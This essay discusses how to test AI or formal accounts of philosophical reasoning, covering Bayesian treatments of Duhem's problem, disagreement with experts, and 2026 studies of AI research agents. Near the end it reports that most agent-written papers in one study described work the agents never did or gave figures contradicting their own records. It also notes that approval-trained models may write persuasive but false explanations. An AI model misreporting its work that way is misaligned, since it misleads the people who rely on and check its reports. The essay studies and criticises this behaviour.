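Jon Dorling tried to solve Duhem's problem with Bayes' theorem. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, goes through his example, in which the moon's motion disagreed with a calculation. The calculation relied on Newton's theory and on the assumption that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. Dorling gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, and treated them as independent. If both were true, the observation couldn't have happened. He took it to be 50 times as likely if the tides mattered as it would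 be if they didn't and Newton was wrong. So

P(theory | observation) = (0.9 × 0.4 × 50) / (0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.897,

P(assumption | observation) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.003.

The theory's probability barely falls, and the assumption is almost certainly false. But Mayo points out that someone who swaps the two sets of numbers gets the opposite result. A designer who is 90% sure of the account can use this calculation to blame the encoding, while a critic who is 90% sure of the encoding can use it to blame the account, and both would be applying Bayes' theorem correctly. Mayo argues that scientists settle such disputes by demanding separate evidence that the assumption is wrong, not by describing their degrees of belief. For example, they would want evidence about the tides that doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts Newton.

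A designer who blames a failure on the encoding should have to find the error in it. Designers sometimes say that no failure counts against the account, because one can always blame the encoding. Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that a logically possible way of saving a theory may still be unreasonable, which is a good answer to the general version of this argument.

A tester can look for the fault by changing one part at a time:

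1. **Change the encoder.** If the account fails on only one of several independent encodings, that encoding is the obvious suspect.
2. **Check the encoding without running the account.** Someone who hasn't seen the original translates the encoding back into ordinary English, and an expert on the original marks what has changed.
3. **Change the settings.** Keep the encoding and try other values, within the range that the tester fixed beforehand.
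4. **Change the account.** Give a rival account or a simple baseline the same encoding. If it succeeds, the encoding probably contained enough information.
5. **Question the answer key.** The supposedly correct answer may be wrong, or the experts may have been answering a slightly different question.

These steps can miss a fault that involves two parts at once. The earlier replay of Gettier's case in the RE model is an example. Here is what happens to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief if the tester changes the weights, the encoding or both:

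| | Original weights | 0.6 for account, 0.3 for systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| One counterexample | One in three chance of rejecting it | One in three chance of rejecting it |
| Two counterexamples | Always keeps it | Always rejects it |

For a tester who starts in the top left, changing only the weights brings no improvement, and changing only the encoding makes the result worse. A tester who tried just one of these changes might conclude that the fault is elsewhere, but changing both makes the agent agree with Gettier every time. When there are only a few parts, it's worth trying every combination, though agreement with Gettier doesn't count as evidence for weights found this way.

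### When the account contradicts the experts

Suppose the tester has ruled out a bad encoding. The account has done well on its other tests, but it classifies an argument as successful when nearly every expert says the argument fails.

Always deferring to the experts is safe in the short run, but it makes the account useless for finding mistakes the experts share, and finding those mistakes is one of the best reasons to want such an account. If designers also change the account after every disagreement, it will gradually become a copy of current opinion.

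Always deferring to the account is worse, because its success elsewhere may not apply to this question. Some arithmetic shows what a tester would need to know. Suppose the account is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the majority of experts is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the account is right with probability

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

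If the experts are right on 90% of questions instead, the figure falls to 0.31. So the choice between the two policies depends on how reliable each side is on questions of this kind, which nobody knows for most philosophical questions.

A third policy is to ask for an explanation of the experts' error, and to accept the account's answer only if the experts agree on reflection that they made that error. This sometimes works very well. Philosophers had missed the inconsistency in Gödel's ontological argument, and a reader who doubts what Leo-II found can check the four steps without having to trust the theorem prover. An explanation should identify the particular step or intuition that went wrong and predict mistakes in other cases, but it doesn't have to be a proof. "The experts are biased" explains nothing, because anyone could say it about any disagreement.

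Bentham's Bulldog makes the related suggestion that philosophers should grade an AI system on how well it reasons, not on whether it agrees with them. He thinks people can usually recognize better philosophy than they can produce, so a grader could learn from a system that does philosophy better than they do. He makes an exception for conclusions so bad that the reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere, such as that the earth is flat.

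Recognizing a good answer isn't always easier than finding one, even though most people can tell that a great philosopher is doing something impressive. Checking whether a chess move is the best available can take as much work as finding it, because the checker has to consider the replies, and the replies to those. Whether a philosophical argument holds up also depends on objections nobody has thought of yet.

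Experts can also accept a bad explanation because it's persuasive. As a control, the tester could write equally polished explanations of errors the experts did not make. For example, the tester could take a simple probability problem that the experts had answered correctly and explain why their answer was wrong. If the experts accept these explanations nearly as often as the real ones, their acceptance is very weak evidence that the real ones are correct. This control matters most when a language model writes the explanations, because companies train such models partly on what people approve of.

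If careful experts still reject the explanation, it seems best to leave the question open and record the disagreement. The designers shouldn't adjust the account to remove it. A later panel may see something the first one missed and agree with the account's conclusion, and the record will then show that the account produced it earlier.

### From checkable questions to open ones

All of this would be easier if success on questions with checkable answers carried over to questions without them. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that assumes it does. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. For instance, one might give a lot of weight to intuitions, while another might favor simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers would test which system did best in mathematics, physical science, forecasting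 and other subjects with checkable answers. They would then ask that system about philosophy and trust its answers.

Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but he thinks it could fail. Good reasoning in science may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require starting from the right intuitions. A system could be excellent at physics without having those intuitions. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

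A tester can check part of this before getting to philosophy. Suppose we rank ten ways of reasoning by how well they do in mathematics, and again by how well they forecast elections. If the two rankings are unrelated, we have little reason to expect either to predict which method is best in ethics. If the rankings are similar across many very different subjects, extending the results to philosophy looks more reasonable. Philosophy could still be an exception, but anyone who claims that it is would need to give a reason.

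### Williamson and Dai on whether philosophy is exceptional

According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Williamson thinks that philosophy is a science, as mathematics is, though not a natural science. He usually argues by taking a supposed difference between philosophy and the other sciences and showing that it misdescribes philosophy or the other sciences, or is too small to matter. For example, many people have thought that philosophers study words and concepts while scientists study the world. Williamson replies that someone working on the theory of knowledge is interested in knowledge, much as an ornithologist is interested in birds and not in the word "bird".

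The post concludes from this that if AI systems can automate the natural and formal sciences, they should be able to automate philosophy too. One reason is that philosophy's methods overlap with those of the sciences. The other is that if philosophers make progress through many small contributions instead of a few strokes of genius, many AI systems could work on small problems in parallel.

Wei Dai finds this hard to believe. In a 2023 comment that the post quotes, he says that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods look different, at least on the surface. He therefore thinks it "seems suspicious" that the same AI methods happen to work equally well for both.

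Commenters on the post suggested what the difference might be. One said that philosophers can never ignore that they work with words and concepts, which might mislead them. Someone replied that every science does this, so it is at most a difference of degree. A further reply was that people doing geometry can define points and lines and then move on, while philosophers also have to study how we form categories, and can do so only by using categories. Another commenter thought that philosophers get stuck in wrong answers more easily, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observation can't correct a hypothesis that nobody can test.

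The point about checking ideas against reality seems the most important for a tester, and Williamson could accept it without changing much of his view. He claims that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, but they differ a great deal. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins needn't be good at topology. So even if philosophy is an ordinary science, success in two or three other sciences doesn't guarantee success in philosophy. The inference that philosophy can be automated is much stronger if AI systems can do all of science, including the parts where nobody can quickly check the result.

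### What AI systems can do without an answer key

So far, AI systems have done much better on the parts of research that people can check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most of the direct evidence it cites comes from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run and Bommasani co-authored, so that evidence isn't independent support.

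In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper and further credits for running experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. The papers got 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

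The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the original authors', but then rejected those ideas based on small or artificial datasets. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections that human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing as before. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

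The graders knew that AI systems had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model and set of tools and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models may do better.

A larger study had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up an existing paper, along with conditions that any good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Someone testing a philosophical account could mark answers the same way. Philosophers often can't say what the right answer to a question is, but they can name an objection that a good answer has to deal with.

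In other cases, having the idea was harder than checking it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models hadn't seen. The task had a clear score, since anyone could measure how much a technique helped, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. This is only one technique, and a hard one to match, but the result suggests that a good way to check answers isn't always enough to find good ones.

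All these failures happened in science. They fit Dai's suspicion that methods which succeed on some problems won't succeed equally on others. But they don't show that philosophy differs from science, because the agents struggled with judgement and new ideas in machine learning and physics too. That supports Williamson's claim that philosophy isn't unusual. It also removes the main reason to expect philosophy to be automated soon, since AI systems haven't yet automated the open-ended parts of science either.

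The evidence from philosophy itself is mixed. Language models have become much better at rating philosophical arguments, even though there is no answer key for the ratings. But extra "thinking" barely helped most of the models from 2025, although it does help with mathematics. Dai's view will look much better if, over the next few years, AI systems become good at open-ended science while their philosophy stays poor, and Williamson's will if the two improve together.

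### How much evidence each use requires

How good an account has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is to suggest objections, because a person reads each suggestion and can ignore the bad ones. The account can be wrong more often than right, as long as it saves its users more time than it wastes. A tester could check this by giving one group of philosophers an hour with a difficult argument and a list of the account's objections, and another group an hour with the argument alone. Judges who don't know which group produced which objections would then count the good ones. The comparison also accounts for the possibility that people given a list stop thinking of objections themselves.

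Language models may already be good enough for this, judging by the reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they could run the code, but they had few new ideas. Philosophers usually have no code to run, so they should expect more false alarms from AI reviewers.

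Ranking arguments requires more evidence, because people may never read the ones at the bottom. The account should agree with experts on held-out cases, clearly beat a baseline that uses only length and style, and give the same ranking when the tester rewords or reorders the arguments. Its users should also keep checking it. Suppose they use it to select the top 50 of 500 arguments, then read a random 50 of the other 450. If one of those 50 is excellent, there are probably around nine excellent arguments among the 450, although an estimate from a single case is very rough. Missing that many might be acceptable for a reading list, but not for a prize or research funding.

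Using the account to settle questions without review would require much stronger evidence. The account would need a record of being right when it contradicted the experts, because its users would have no other protection against its mistakes. They would also need evidence that this record carries over to open questions. To be 95% confident that an account is wrong less than 1% of the time, a tester would need it to get about 300 independent questions right in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Philosophers have settled far fewer than 300 major questions, and they settled many of the smaller ones by similar arguments, so those are hardly independent.

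Current AI systems are far from deserving this kind of trust. In Welleck's study, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. The reviewers discovered this by comparing the papers with those records. An argument about free will leaves no such record, so a reader would have to find a mistake by thinking through the argument, which is the work the account was supposed to replace.
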